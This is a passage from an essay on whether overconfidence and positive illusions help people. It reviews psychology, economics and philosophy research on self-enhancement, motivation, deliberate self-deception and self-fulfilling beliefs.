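If overestimating one's ability itself makes people happier, then happiness should rise with self-view among equally able people, and the less able should be happier among people who think equally well of themselves. If a favourable self-view helps regardless of its accuracy, happiness should still rise with self-view among equally able people, but ability should make little or no difference among people who think equally well of themselves.

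In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) compared these and other possibilities using five studies with 2,823 people. They tested participants' reasoning and vocabulary and measured six indicators of how well they were doing personally and socially. A favourable self-view was the best predictor of most of the indicators, while self-enhancement as such had a few effects. The results generally did not support the idea that accuracy is best or that a slight overestimate is. Joyce He and Stéphane Côté tested five rival theories and also found no support for them, according to The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019).

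If a favourable self-view is what makes people happy, both sides have a problem. A grant writer who correctly believes her chance is 60% would get as much happiness from the belief as one who is wrong, so the falsehood adds nothing. But a writer whose true chance is 40% might also be happier believing it is 60%, and she can't believe that without being wrong. To get that happiness from an accurate belief, she would have to find something else about herself to think well of.

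### First impressions and the years after

The evidence on how other people see self-enhancers is more mixed. Dufner and colleagues found that strangers viewed self-enhancers slightly more favourably than they viewed others (a correlation of .11), but people who already knew them did not (−.04, not significantly different from zero). People who overrated their competence or assertiveness struck others as more capable and dominant, but less warm. In one study of 124 people that Schimmack lists, the correlation between self-enhancement and how well-adjusted others judged a person to be fell from .36 at first to −.11 later. These findings fit the idea that false confidence helps in a job interview or a sales pitch, where the parties may never meet again, but they give less reason to expect it to help among colleagues.

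The effects of false confidence on the person who has it may also fade. Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students* describes two studies that the psychologists Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer published in 2001. In the first, 360 students worked in teams of five and then ranked everyone's contribution. About a third ranked themselves much higher than their teammates did, and only these students felt much happier after the task.

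The second study followed 508 students through college. Robins and Beer counted students as self-enhancers if they expected much better grades than their school grades and test scores justified. These students began college confident and happy, but their self-esteem and interest in their studies fell each year. They did no better academically than other students and were no more likely to graduate.

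The academic result is strong evidence against a benefit to performance. Students know things about themselves that their school records don't show, such as how hard they intend to work. So even if confidence had no effect, those who expected more than their records justified should have done somewhat better, but they didn't. The fall in self-esteem is harder to interpret, because people who start unusually high on any measure tend to drop back towards the average.

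Robins later co-wrote a study with a more favourable result. *Positive illusions in the academic context* (Chung, Schriber and Robins, 2016) followed 264 students for four years and found that self-enhancement tended to go with better outcomes when it was measured by how students compared themselves with others. As with Ana, that measure can count students as self-enhancers because they really are better than average.

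### Acting on an inflated estimate

The studies so far mostly measure how confident people feel and how others see them. Economists have studied what happens when people bet money on their own ability. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) tested whether overconfidence leads too many people to start businesses.

In the experiment described in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019), each participant begins a round with $10 and decides whether to enter a market that has room for two, four, six or eight winners. The winners share $50, with more for those who rank higher, and every other entrant loses $10. If there is room for four, the prizes are $20, $15, $10 and $5, so eight entrants would make $10 in total and ten would lose $10. Rankings are random in 12 rounds and depend on scores in a quiz or a set of puzzles in the other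 12. Since the same people play both kinds of round, a taste for gambling can't explain a difference in how often they enter.

Camerer and Lovallo found that more people entered when skill decided the rankings, which reduced the entrants' profits. Entry was highest among people who had signed up knowing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that the other participants had also signed up because they thought they were good at quizzes. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, and from these forecasts Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the main cause of the extra entry was overconfidence rather than a failure to predict the number of entrants.

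The finding has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. When Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women, they found only very weak evidence that skill-based rankings reduced profits, and people who had signed up for a test of skill entered less often. A second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, showed no sign of overconfident entry. In a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues, summarised in Jason Collins's *Overconfidence*, too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. This matches what Moore and Healy found with easy and hard quizzes.

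Entrepreneurs seem very optimistic. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 of them and found that 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had that good a chance. A 2007 survey by Koellinger and colleagues found that new businesses were less likely to survive in countries where entrepreneurs were more confident.

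But entrepreneurs can be overoptimistic even if people in general are not. Suppose everyone who considers starting a business has a 40% chance of success, and half of them guess 60% while the other half guess 20%. Their guesses are right on average. But if people start a business only when they think their chance is above 50%, every founder will have overestimated it by 20 points. The founders trusted a rough guess too much and need not have been flattering themselves, but they lose as much money as they would if they had been.

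Taylor and Brown offer a partial defence against such harms, citing a 1989 study by Gollwitzer and Kinney in which people's illusions were modest while they were making a decision and much stronger once they were carrying it out. If that is generally true, people are most overconfident when they have least left to decide. But someone carrying out a long project has to keep deciding whether to continue, and if she has stopped weighing her chances, she may miss the point at which she should give up.

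### The case for calibrated confidence

The psychologist Don Moore argues in *Perfectly Confident* (2020) that people should be as confident as the evidence warrants, because misjudging their chances leads them to take on things that will fail or pass up things that would succeed. He doubts that the extra effort overconfidence produces makes up for the bad choices it causes, partly because in his experiments with Tenney and Logg, optimism kept people searching for longer but improved their results less than observers expected.

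His argument is most persuasive when people have to choose between options. Suppose the grant writer has time for only one proposal. The project she loves has a 40% chance of funding and a duller one has a 50% chance. If she added 20 points to both estimates, she would still pick the right one. But people are likely to overestimate the chances of the projects they care about most. If she adds 20 points only to her favourite, she will choose it and lower her chance of funding by 10 percentage points, however hard she then works on it. This kind of wishful thinking damages discrimination as well as calibration.

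A defender of positive illusions can accept all of this and reply that feeling hopeful is valuable in itself. The studies that followed people over time suggest that self-enhancers do end up feeling somewhat better. Persistence may also be valuable even when most attempts fail. Taylor and Brown quote Bandura's view that accurate judgments of one's own ability "can be self-limiting", because people who attempt only what they can routinely do will rarely fail but will never surpass themselves. A scientist who spends ten years on a problem because she overrates her chances may well be worse off, but if one in fifty such scientists succeeds, everyone else may benefit.

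This reply is most convincing when little depends on the estimate. A patient who wrongly thinks she is coping better than most others on her ward feels less distress, and the mistake does her no harm as long as she keeps taking her medicine. The reply is less convincing for Robins and Beer's students, whose good feelings faded while they still had years of college left. It also assumes that hope and persistence depend on the mistake, but Taylor and Brown left open whether people could be just as healthy without illusions.

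## The view that accurate beliefs can motivate just as well

How hard a person works depends on what she expects to achieve and how much she wants it, and a change in either can lead to the same effort. Someone who defends accurate beliefs can therefore accept that false confidence makes people work harder, and even that the extra work does them good, but argue that they don't need the false belief. They could instead raise the stakes or follow a different rule for making decisions, without changing their estimate of their chances.

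### Raising the stakes

When the impatient grant writer sits down to write, she counts a future grant at two thirds of its value. Her effort is then

effort = weight on the future × value of a grant × believed chance

With an accurate belief, she chooses ⅔ × 1 × 0.4, or 0.27, although beforehand she would have chosen 0.40. Believing that her chance is 60% would raise her choice to 0.40, but so would anything else that increased the product by half.

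Suppose she leaves a deposit with a friend, who agrees to pay her half the value of a grant each time she wins one. Each grant is now worth 1.5 to her, so her effort is ⅔ × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. If she deposits 0.08, the amount she can expect to get back, the arrangement costs her nothing on average.

| Remedy | Value of a grant to her | Believed chance | Effort | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
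| None | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.071 |
| False belief | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Commitment | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The commitment does as well as the false belief and interferes less with her other decisions. Because she knows that her chance is 40%, she would take the other job worth 0.10, which she would turn down if she held the false belief.

But she has to foresee her impatience, since a person who expects to be diligent sees no reason to leave a deposit. She also needs a friend who will hold her to the terms, and she has to tolerate more risk, because in an unlucky year she loses the deposit as well as the grants. For someone who can't meet these conditions, a false belief might still be the best remedy available.

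### Biased choices and biased beliefs

According to error management theory, when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, natural selection favours making the less harmful one more often. Mistaking a stick for a snake wastes a few seconds, for example, but failing to notice a real snake can be fatal. Some evolutionary theorists conclude that people have evolved to hold false beliefs, including overconfidence. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) reply that the argument supports the evolution of biased choices, which don't require biased beliefs.

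Let z be the harm from missing an opportunity divided by the harm from trying and failing. In the simplest version of McKay and Efferson's model, a person should try whenever her chance of success is above 1/(1 + z). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the opportunity is only three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%, so she should try even when nearly three in four such attempts would fail. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

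McKay and Efferson imagine the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. He minds rejection so little that he will approach any woman if he thinks his chance of success is above 1%. If he correctly believes it is 2%, he approaches every woman he meets and is slapped in the face 98% of the time. His belief is accurate, even though an onlooker might think him deluded.

McKay and Efferson think that some of their colleagues confuse acting as if something were true with believing it. Haselton and Nettle, two leading proponents of error management theory, define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, anyone who acts on a long shot believes it will succeed. Johnson and Fowler switch from beliefs to decisions in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), an early version of their work on animals fighting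 over a resource. They ask why evolution would fail to reward correct beliefs, but answer that unbiased decisions are not always the most profitable.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives a cleaner example, a gamble that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses $1. Someone who knows these odds will take the gamble because it is worth about $99 on average, even though they will nearly always lose the dollar. The paper also reports an experiment in which unequal payoffs led people to make more of the cheap mistakes and fewer of the expensive ones. A prompt meant to activate people's bias toward suspecting that someone is behind an event had no detectable effect on their choices. This is only weak evidence against a role for biased beliefs, since the prompt may not have changed what anyone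 believed.

If people could always form accurate beliefs and act on them as they liked, a false belief could never do better. McKay and Efferson illustrate this with someone who hears an object coming towards her. It is safer to be ready too early than too late, and underestimating the arrival time would make her early. But she would do better still to estimate the time correctly and get ready in advance. A false belief helps only if something rules out the accurate one. For example, accurate estimates might take too much brain tissue.

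In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) make a related criticism of theories that explain overconfidence by its benefits in fights or in deceiving others. They argue that a biased belief can be optimal, although a biased outcome never is. The impatient grant writer could be an example, since her overestimate cancels out her impatience and she does the right amount of work. But the theorist then has to explain why evolution left the impatience in place and added a false belief to offset it. Marshall and colleagues suggest studying how the mechanisms that produce behaviour limit what evolution can do.

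Other theorists think such limits are common. Johnson and colleagues (2013) argue that humans needed to evolve biases in order to behave adaptively. McKay himself had already defended an exception to the case for accuracy. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured in their own right, as opposed to policies of acting boldly or cautiously without any false belief. They concluded that only positive illusions qualified. In *Evolving beliefs*, they recount opposing criticisms of this conclusion. Konečni suggested that positive illusions might just be policies too, while Haselton, Buss and Johnson argued that real false beliefs might produce the right behaviour more effectively than a policy would.

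This is hard to settle by watching what people do. In an experiment by Wilke and Barrett that McKay and Efferson discuss, participants guessed whether the next item in a random sequence would be a hit or a miss, and tended to guess that streaks would continue. Their guesses could reflect a false belief in streaks, but someone who knew the sequence was random could have guessed the same way without losing anything, because every guess had the same chance of earning the same money. To reveal a false belief, an experimenter has to arrange the payoffs so that people who hold it choose differently from people who don't.

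### Optimism in an algorithm's choices

With an algorithm, a programmer can check directly that the belief and the choice are separate. The upper-confidence-bound rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002, is for choosing repeatedly between options whose average rewards are unknown. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Before each choice, the algorithm gives each option a score:

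score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries so far, n is the number of tries of that option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The algorithm picks the option with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the algorithm tries that option more often.

Suppose the algorithm has tried option A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and option B four times, with an average of 0.4. A's bonus is then about 0.30 and B's is about 1.52, which makes their scores about 0.80 and 1.92, so the algorithm picks B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, the algorithm will try B 54 more times in a row before it returns to A.

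The algorithm's estimate of B's average reward is 0.4 throughout, even though its optimistic choice of B might lead an observer to conclude that it overrates B. The score of 1.92 can't be an estimate of that average, because no average can exceed 1. The bonus reflects the value of finding out more about B. Four tries reveal little, and if B turned out to be better than A, the algorithm could choose it from then on.

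This example leaves out most of what makes motivation difficult for people. An algorithm doesn't get discouraged, and it acts on the scores it calculates. A person can agree that an unpromising project deserves another try and still not start. The bonus also makes sense only when there will be later choices to improve, so it gives no reason to favour a doubtful option on the last try. The example shows that accurate estimates and optimistic choices are compatible, but not whether people can combine them.

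### Bets worth taking at poor odds

The writer Julia Galef thinks people can stay motivated without false confidence. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), she disputes the common advice that company founders must feel sure of success to work hard enough. She recommends thinking about expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose you win $1,000 if you roll a six and lose $1 if you don't. You will probably lose, but the bet is worth about $166 on average.

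Galef's main examples are Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. Bezos guessed that about one in ten internet startups succeeded, adjusted upwards for his own talents, and gave Amazon a 30% chance. Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about 10% each. Both men thought that success would be extremely valuable and that they could live with failure.

These cases show that some people can work hard when they think their odds are poor. They are much weaker evidence that realistic founders do as well as overconfident ones, because Galef draws on people who became famous for succeeding. Musk's estimates may also have been inaccurate, and Galef wonders whether he was underconfident. Her method also depends on the size of the prize. If the grant writer's fifth proposal isn't worth the effort, calculating its expected value will give her a reason not to write it.

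Galef concedes that what keeps people going from day to day is last week's milestone, a presentation due tomorrow or the latest emergency, rather than expected value. Expected value helps when they are deciding whether to take a risk, or looking back on one. So it offers little to the impatient grant writer, whose trouble starts when she sits down to work. But if people seldom think about their chances while they are working, overestimating them may not help much either.

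Knowing the odds can also make failure easier to bear. A writer who knows that each submission has a 40% chance of acceptance should expect four rejections in a row about 13% of the time. A writer who believes the chance is 60% should expect them less than 3% of the time, so she will be more shocked by them and may give up sooner. Galef and her interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, recommend thinking of risky projects as a series of bets. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success.

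Galef also answers the argument that people must believe in their success to persuade others of it. She distinguishes epistemic confidence, which is how sure someone is about what is true, from social confidence, which is how self-assured they seem. Bezos told early investors that Amazon had about a 70% chance of failing, and they invested anyway, impressed by his energy and preparation. In an article for NBC Bay Area, Galef describes a 2012 study in which researchers filmed students working in small groups and had other people rate how capable each one seemed. The ratings depended mostly on how much the students took part and how relaxed they looked, and hardly at all on how certain they claimed to be. A second study, which used actors trained to display different combinations of the two kinds of confidence, had similar results.

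This seems to conflict with Schwardmann and van der Weele's interviews, in which contestants' private confidence raised their ratings even when they announced the same number. But private confidence may work through voice and posture, the same cues observers responded to in the studies Galef describes. The question is whether people can learn the manner without the belief. Galef recommends practising speaking up, hiring a speech coach and improving one's posture. The actors could evidently show these cues on demand, but they had trained to do so and were not trying to raise money for a company they expected to fail.

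### Acting as if one will succeed

Philosophers have described another way to separate confidence from belief. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't produce at will, and acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise when reasoning, which they can adopt by choice. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and build her case on that premise while believing that he is guilty.

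Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), emphasises that people accept a claim for some purposes and not for others. Someone planning building work may budget as if it will cost the builder's highest estimate. If a friend offered a prize for the closest guess at the final bill, she would name a lower figure.

Similarly, the grant writer could assume while drafting a proposal that she will win, and so plan the project in detail and line up colleagues to work on it. When deciding how many proposals to write, or whether to borrow money against a grant she hasn't yet won, she would go back to her estimate of 40%.

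An agent who accepts a claim can reason from it, but accepting it may not change how she feels. On Cohen's account, feeling that a claim is true is part of believing it, not of accepting it. A lawyer who accepts that she will win may prepare thoroughly and still be nervous in court. If confidence improves performance by calming nerves, as Compte and Postlewaite suppose, acceptance might not bring that benefit.

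Another proposal is to be accurate while deciding and optimistic while acting. A 1989 experiment by Gollwitzer and Kinney suggests that people already do this to some extent. They asked some participants to think about a personal decision they had not yet made, and others to plan how to carry out one they had made. Everyone then judged how much control they had over a light that came on regardless of what they did. When the light came on often, the planners thought they had more control than the people who were still deciding. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, found that planners also rated themselves more favourably and felt less vulnerable to misfortune.

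The grant writer could decide in January, with 40% in mind, to write four proposals. She could then be as hopeful as she liked while writing them, as long as she had set a date for deciding again. This would limit the damage from false confidence, but it wouldn't give her the benefits of confidence without the error, since the planners in these experiments held inflated beliefs. Their optimism also extended to the light, which had nothing to do with their personal projects, so a writer hopeful about her proposals might also become too hopeful about an investment she was considering that week.

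### Planning for failure

Some people perform well while expecting to do badly. Norem and Cantor (1986), in *Defensive Pessimism*, describe people who set low expectations before a test, worry about what could go wrong, and use the worry to prepare. In one experiment with anagrams and puzzles, the defensive pessimists expected to do worse than the optimists but did about as well. When the experimenters told some of the defensive pessimists that their past grades gave them reason to expect success, those students did worse.

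So high expectations aren't necessary for good performance, and encouragement can do harm. But the experiment doesn't show that accurate expectations motivate people, because the defensive pessimists' expectations were also inaccurate. Norem and Cantor describe them as unrealistically low, given how well the pessimists had done before. The pessimists resemble the student in Bénabou and Tirole's account who attributes her good grades to luck so that she keeps studying. Underestimating themselves may motivate them in the way that overestimating themselves motivates other people.

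The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied a method called mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the result she wants and then the main obstacle to it. In *Self-regulation strategies improve self-discipline in adolescents*, Duckworth, Grant and colleagues (2011) combined this method with plans for handling obstacles in a 30-minute written exercise. They gave it to half of a group of 66 high school students preparing for an important exam, and the other half did an unrelated writing exercise. The first half then completed over 60% more practice questions. The exercise increased practice without including any claim that students were likely to succeed, although some of the gain may have come from the plans.

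In experiments that Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter published in 2001, mental contrasting strengthened people's commitment when they expected to succeed and weakened it when they didn't. This would help the grant writer put her effort into her better proposals, but only if her expectations were accurate enough for her to identify them. It would not help a scientist who wanted to keep working on a problem that she would probably never solve.

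### Keeping a false belief in a compartment

All these methods may fail for someone whose energy depends on expecting to succeed. Raising the stakes could even make her more nervous. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, concluded that such people should sometimes deceive themselves deliberately. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), he argues that people don't control their motivation directly, and that certain beliefs gave him energy he couldn't get any other way, even though he knew they were false.

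Soares's solution was to keep these beliefs in mental compartments. For example, he thought it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood, but he treated this as certain when he faced a difficult technical problem. He also told himself that his willpower never ran out, which stopped him from using tiredness as an excuse too early, though he still stopped when he was really exhausted. He calls these "local" beliefs, and says he checked them against his "global" beliefs, which remained accurate. He warns readers not to let a false belief leak out of its compartment.

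He also describes a riskier technique, in which a person makes herself intuitively believe something she consciously rejects. Soares had done this with the belief that an AI-caused disaster was very likely within twenty years, although he consciously thought the timing was much less certain. This belief wasn't confined to particular situations and affected him whenever he wasn't paying attention. He advised most people not to try the technique because it could cause guilt and severe stress.

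Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued seven years earlier that nobody can choose to be biased only where it helps. In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007), he considers a driver who would be happier if she overrated her skill. To judge whether the happiness is worth the danger, she needs to know how likely she is to crash, which depends on how well she really drives. Once she knows, she would have to forget it, and then forget that she had forgotten. If she stays biased without finding out, she hasn't chosen the best bias for herself, because she doesn't know how much danger it puts her in.

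The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a closely related puzzle, which is that a person who knows she is trying to deceive herself should see through the attempt. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, forgetting solves part of this problem, but the earlier self still has to judge whether hiding the bad news will help.

Soares avoids the problem Yudkowsky describes because he keeps the accurate view and can consult it when he chooses what to put in a compartment and when he makes a serious decision. But he writes that he doesn't fully believe what is in the compartment and only acts as if he does, so it is unclear whether this counts as belief. It is close to what Cohen calls acceptance. If that is enough to motivate him, his experience supports the view that people can keep accurate beliefs and still get the motivational benefit. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against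 the riskier technique, because a person whose intuitions are wrong has to notice every time she needs to overrule them.

The main practical danger of false confidence is that one false belief can lead to others. Galef gives the example of a man who overrates his own attractiveness. When few women want to date him, he decides that women are shallow. When his friends disagree, he decides that they are only saying what is socially acceptable, so he now distrusts the people who could correct his original mistake.

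*A Dialogue on Doublethink* (2014), a reply to Soares on the website LessWrong, describes a false belief with subtler side effects. Its author was often late, and learned to move deadlines earlier in their mind and then forget the real ones. If a flight left at 2:30, they sincerely believed it left at 2:00. The author was then early for almost everything for about three years, although Compte and Postlewaite predict that a trick like this will soon fail, as it does for people who set their watches fast. There were some close calls, such as nearly leaving a meeting before it was due to start, so the author scheduled reminders of the true time.

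The author eventually gave up the technique because it had affected how they handled other evidence. Someone who sometimes ignores signs of being wrong has to pause at each one to decide whether to ignore it, and may end up not examining it. For months the author had sincerely denied resenting a partner's requests, and they recognised the resentment only after abandoning deliberate self-deception. After that, they noticed and acted on confusion several times a day, up from a couple of times a week. They were also sometimes late again. The count comes from one person who had just resolved to look for confusion, so it is weak evidence of how often deliberate self-deception affects the handling of other evidence.

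Soares was not persuaded, replying that many people he knew were held back by a lack of motivation, not by inaccurate beliefs, and that some of them reasoned better than he did but struggled to get things done. For such people, a small loss of accuracy could be worth a large gain in energy. He later added a note to his original essay disowning it. In it, he tells readers they can get all the benefits he described without making their beliefs less accurate, but he doesn't explain how.

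## The view that confidence can make itself true

In the cases discussed so far, a person who raised her confidence above what the evidence supported mostly ended up with a false belief. But confidence can also raise her chance of success, and sometimes the increase may be large enough to make her higher estimate correct. She would then have formed the belief without enough evidence, but it would be accurate once she held it.

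### The climber's leap

The best-known example comes from William James. In a passage that *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reprints, he imagines climbing in the Alps and reaching a dangerous position that he can escape only by "a terrible leap". He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he feels confident, his feet will be steady, and he may manage a jump that would otherwise be impossible. If he is afraid, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair, and fall. James adds that he might hesitate in the same way if he had just read "The Ethics of Belief", in which William Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence.

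James used the leap again in a later essay, where he claimed more generally that faith in an uncertain result is often "the only thing that makes the result come true" (Quote Garden, *Quotations from “Is Life Worth Living?” by William James*).

The example is unusually favourable to confidence. The climber lacks evidence either that he will succeed or that he will fail. He has to jump whatever he believes, so confidence can't lead him to take a leap he should have refused. Even so, James says hope makes the climber "sure" of success, which may be too strong. If confidence raised his chance from 30% to 70%, it might well save his life, but he would still be wrong to feel certain.

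### When such a belief is accurate

Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, works out the mathematics using an imaginary mind reader. She measures how confident you are that an event will happen, then sets the chance of the event according to a rule that you know. If c is your confidence and f(c) is the chance that results from it, your confidence is accurate only when

c = f(c)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. How many there are depends on the rule.

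Suppose that on one task, the chance of success rises steadily with confidence c, following f(c) = 0.2 + 0.5c. Confidence is accurate when it equals the chance of success, so the only accurate level is 0.4. On another task, the chance of success is 0.1 if c is below 0.5, and 0.8 otherwise.

| Confidence | Chance on the sloping task | Overestimate | Chance on the threshold task | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
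| 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On the sloping task, raising confidence from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, which is still 0.2 below the agent's confidence. More confidence always improves her chance, but any confidence above 0.4 is false. Compte and Postlewaite's model has this form. The benefit also shrinks with experience. Someone who starts at 0.8 and finds that she succeeds 60% of the time will lower her confidence to 0.6, which lowers her chance to 0.5, and so on down to 0.4.

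On the threshold task, confidence levels of 0.1 and 0.8 are both accurate, so a person can be highly confident and still have a true belief. If she starts at 0.6, she will succeed 80% of the time, and experience will raise her confidence to 0.8 and keep it there. But someone who starts at 0.4 will succeed only 10% of the time, so her confidence will fall to 0.1 and her results will keep confirming her pessimism.

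Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of the two levels she should choose, and the worse one may even score better. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 if she holds 0.1 and 0.16 if she holds 0.8, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. On the sloping task, her expected score is 0.2 + 0.1c, so she would score best with no confidence at all, although her true chance would then be 20%. The Brier score rewards honest estimates only when the estimates don't affect the outcome. Reaber notes that a person who tried to maximise her expected accuracy would choose the accurate level furthest from one half, and he finds it implausible that rationality requires this.

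For some tasks, there may be no accurate level of confidence. Suppose a student revises only when she doubts that she will pass, so her chance of passing is 0.9 if her confidence is 0.5 or less and 0.1 if it is higher. No level of confidence she could have would match her chance. Reaber credits Herbert Simon with observing that this can't happen if the chance changes smoothly with confidence, because a smooth curve always has at least one point where the two are equal.

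### Velleman on choosing what to believe

The philosopher David Velleman argues that when a belief would make itself true, a person is free to adopt it because she wants it to be true. He developed this idea to explain intentions. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that, on Velleman's view, someone who intends to do something believes that this very belief will lead her to do it. If she is deciding between soup and salad, she can correctly predict either one. Velleman calls her future "epistemically open" because the present state of the world doesn't determine which prediction she must make to be right.

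Not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* gives the example of an insomniac whose expectation of staying awake may keep him awake, but doesn't come from wanting to stay awake. He is like the person stuck at 0.1 on the threshold task.

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, sets out Velleman's argument and tests it on a case in which an eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Normally you should wait for evidence before believing something, because evidence leads you to the truth. But here you know that the belief will be true as soon as you form it. A rule that made you wait for evidence would not save you from any error, so Velleman sees no reason to follow one.

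The philosopher Paul Grice had already raised the main objection. Suppose a man will go to London only if he accepts that he will. His acceptance is part of the evidence that he will go, so he can't use that evidence to decide whether to accept it. He has to form his belief before that evidence is complete, though other people can base theirs on it. Velleman replies that such a person is "running toward" the evidence, because his belief supplies it. Reaber takes Velleman's side, though he says he has no decisive argument. He asks what good it would do to forbid such beliefs, since that wouldn't make anyone more accurate or better calibrated.

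Antill (2018) sharpens the objection in *Epistemic freedom revisited*. Suppose you know that you would be right whether you believed that you will be a millionaire or that you won't. You still don't know which belief is true. Wanting the money doesn't settle this, because it isn't evidence that you will get it.

Antill argues in the earlier work that you control whether you become rich, so you can treat the question as a decision and ask which outcome would be better. He doesn't conclude that you should turn down the million dollars. An example from Reaber shows how similar believing and deciding can be. A king executes each prisoner with a probability equal to his adviser's confidence that the prisoner will die. Any level of confidence is therefore accurate, and after many days the adviser may come to think that he is simply deciding who lives.

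Velleman and Antill would both let someone facing the threshold task adopt a confidence of 0.8. Neither argument extends to a confidence of 0.8 on the sloping task, because that belief would still be false after she adopted it. Antill illustrates the difference with a tennis player who plays better when she believes she will win. The belief may be enough for her to beat an opponent who is only slightly stronger, but against a much stronger one she will still lose, despite playing better.

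She also needs some reason, though not certainty, to think that her task has a threshold. If she thinks the sloping and threshold rules are equally likely, she can average them, and the accurate levels become 0.2 and about 0.67. At 0.67, her chance would be 0.53 under the sloping rule and 0.8 under the threshold rule, which averages 0.67. But she may be unable to reach that level. Reaber points out that someone who has always ended up at the same fixed point has good reason to expect to end up there again. A person who has often lost her nerve would therefore have evidence that she will lose it this time.

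### Marušić on resolving to do what one will probably fail to do

A smoker who decides to quit knows that most people who try start smoking again. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić, 2012) cites a medical journal's statement that ex-smokers often try eight to ten times before they quit for good. If the smoker believes she will quit, she seems to ignore this evidence. But if she tells her friends she has decided to quit and will probably fail, her decision doesn't sound serious. She would also have little reason to move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

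Marušić concludes that the smoker should believe she will quit, provided that quitting is up to her and that it is rational for her to decide to do it. Her doctor has the same evidence but should expect her to relapse, because the doctor is predicting what she will do, while she is deciding it. Hieronymi (2026) illustrates the distinction with someone who expects to lose a match. He needs evidence, such as his opponent's record, if he is predicting the loss, but a reason to lose, such as a bribe, if he is deciding to throw the match.

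This argument may justify the smoker's belief, but it doesn't make the belief accurate. Marušić assumes that the smoker remains likely to fail even after seriously deciding to quit. If 100 smokers feel sure that they will quit and 20 do, the group is badly overconfident, however sincere each of them was. So Marušić defends a kind of false confidence, whereas Velleman's argument covers beliefs that come true.

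Critics reply that the smoker should still base her beliefs about herself on evidence. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves, so they must consider how they are likely to go wrong. If the smoker expects to give in after two drinks, for example, she should stay away from bars. Marušić answers that she can use evidence to decide whether to adopt a goal and how to pursue it, as when a runner trains hard because marathons are difficult, but she shouldn't use it to predict that she will fail. This answer is not very convincing, because bars are a danger to her only if she would probably smoke in one. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, acknowledge that it is hard to explain how people can take evidence into account without turning their decisions into predictions.

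The smoker could instead resolve only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015) describes Marušić's reply to the same suggestion about promises. If trying includes resisting temptation, she has evidence that she will fail at that too. If it doesn't, she has hardly committed herself to anything.

But she can show that she is serious without predicting success. She can throw away her cigarettes, tell her friends not to give her any, and admit that most people need several attempts. Knowing the odds may also make a relapse easier to bear, just as it makes rejections easier for the grant writer.

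Marušić sets a limit on such beliefs. He told 3:AM Magazine that an impossible action is not up to us, unlike one that is merely difficult. In his analysis, an action is up to someone if she won't fail as long as she keeps trying. Morton and Paul object in *Grit* (2019) that people with difficult long-term goals seldom know whether they meet this condition. A new PhD student can't tell whether continued effort will be enough, so she can't use Marušić's argument to set aside the evidence that it won't.

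### Morton and Paul on grit

Morton and Paul think that people often give up because setbacks persuade them that they won't succeed, rather than because they lack willpower. They argue that someone committed to a goal can reasonably demand stronger evidence than an onlooker would before lowering her estimate of her chances. A student choosing between subjects can reasonably drop English after one disastrous paper. But once she has committed herself to physics, one bad exam shouldn't convince her that she can't do it. She should still remember the result and use it to improve how she studies. If the bad results continue, she should eventually lower her estimate sharply.

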